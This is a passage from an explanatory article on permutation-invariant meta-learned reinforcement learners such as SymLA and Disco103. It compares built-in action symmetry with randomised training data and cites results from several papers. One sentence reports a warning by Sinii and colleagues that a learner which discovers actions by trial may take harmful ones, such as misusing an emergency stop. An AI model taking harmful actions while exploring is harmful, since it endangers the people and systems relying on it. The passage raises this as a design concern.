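Luo also reversed the actions in Breakout partway through a lifetime. Disco103's return was 9.8 before the change and 8.8 at the end. A2C and PPO ended at about 5, although they also treat actions alike, so symmetry does not guarantee a quick recovery. In Catch, Disco103 appeared to recover better than DQN, but it did slightly worse when both stored the same amount of past experience.

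### When the order of actions is informative

The order of actions can contain useful information. If ten actions set a car's speed, ordered from slow to fast, the result of action 6 gives some information about the result of action 7. A permutation-invariant learner starts each lifetime without this information. SymLA's published code also flattens images into a list, so the learner starts without information about which pixels are neighbours.

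*Breaking the Grid* (2026) tests a method that uses distances between actions. In a maze with a regular action structure, an agent trained with this method kept most of its performance when two actuators were added, while a competing method failed. Shuffling the actuators made every method fail. The assumption about neighbouring actions therefore helped when the familiar structure was slightly extended, but not when that structure was removed.

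Sinii and colleagues warn that a model that learns what actions do by trying them may take harmful ones in the process. A designer who knows that one action is an emergency stop therefore has good reason to keep its meaning fixed.

### Symmetry or randomised data

Built-in symmetry covers every order of the inputs and actions, even if meta-training includes only one. Randomised data doesn't guarantee this, because the network may memorise the variants. CartPole's four observations and two actions have only 48 possible orders, few enough for the network to memorise. With 18 actions, there are about 6 × 10¹⁵ orders of the actions alone, so the network cannot memorise them all, but it still has to learn a general method from a sample.

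*Permutation Equivariant Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding* (2025) gives some theoretical support for the built-in approach. It proves that building this kind of symmetry into a model of an environment cannot raise an upper bound on the gap between the model's training and test errors. The proof does not cover learned learners, and reducing that bound does not guarantee a smaller gap.

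Randomised data works with almost any network, but it makes training harder. *PeRL* (2025) shuffled the order of the images when training a model to reason about several of them. Using two shuffled copies of each example improved results on most benchmarks, but the paper reports that this may reduce reasoning performance and training efficiency.

Both approaches have been scaled up, though not with SymLA's architecture. *Vintix II* (2026) trains a transformer on data from many domains and reports much better results on unseen tasks than earlier models of its kind. Meta-training Disco103, a learned update rule, took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores. Oh and colleagues report that the rules they discovered also work for agents with many more parameters than the agents used in meta-training. Gaspard's much smaller rule, trained only on games with four actions, ran unchanged on games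 with 3 to 18 actions. These rules are flexible because they train a new policy in each environment, which takes far longer than the few episodes a black-box learner may get.

Training data also allows a compromise that exact symmetry does not. A designer can keep the usual order of actions in nine out of ten lifetimes and shuffle it in the rest. An ideal learner trained on this mix would try the usual order first and abandon it if the results were poor, while SymLA would have to learn what each action does from scratch in every lifetime.
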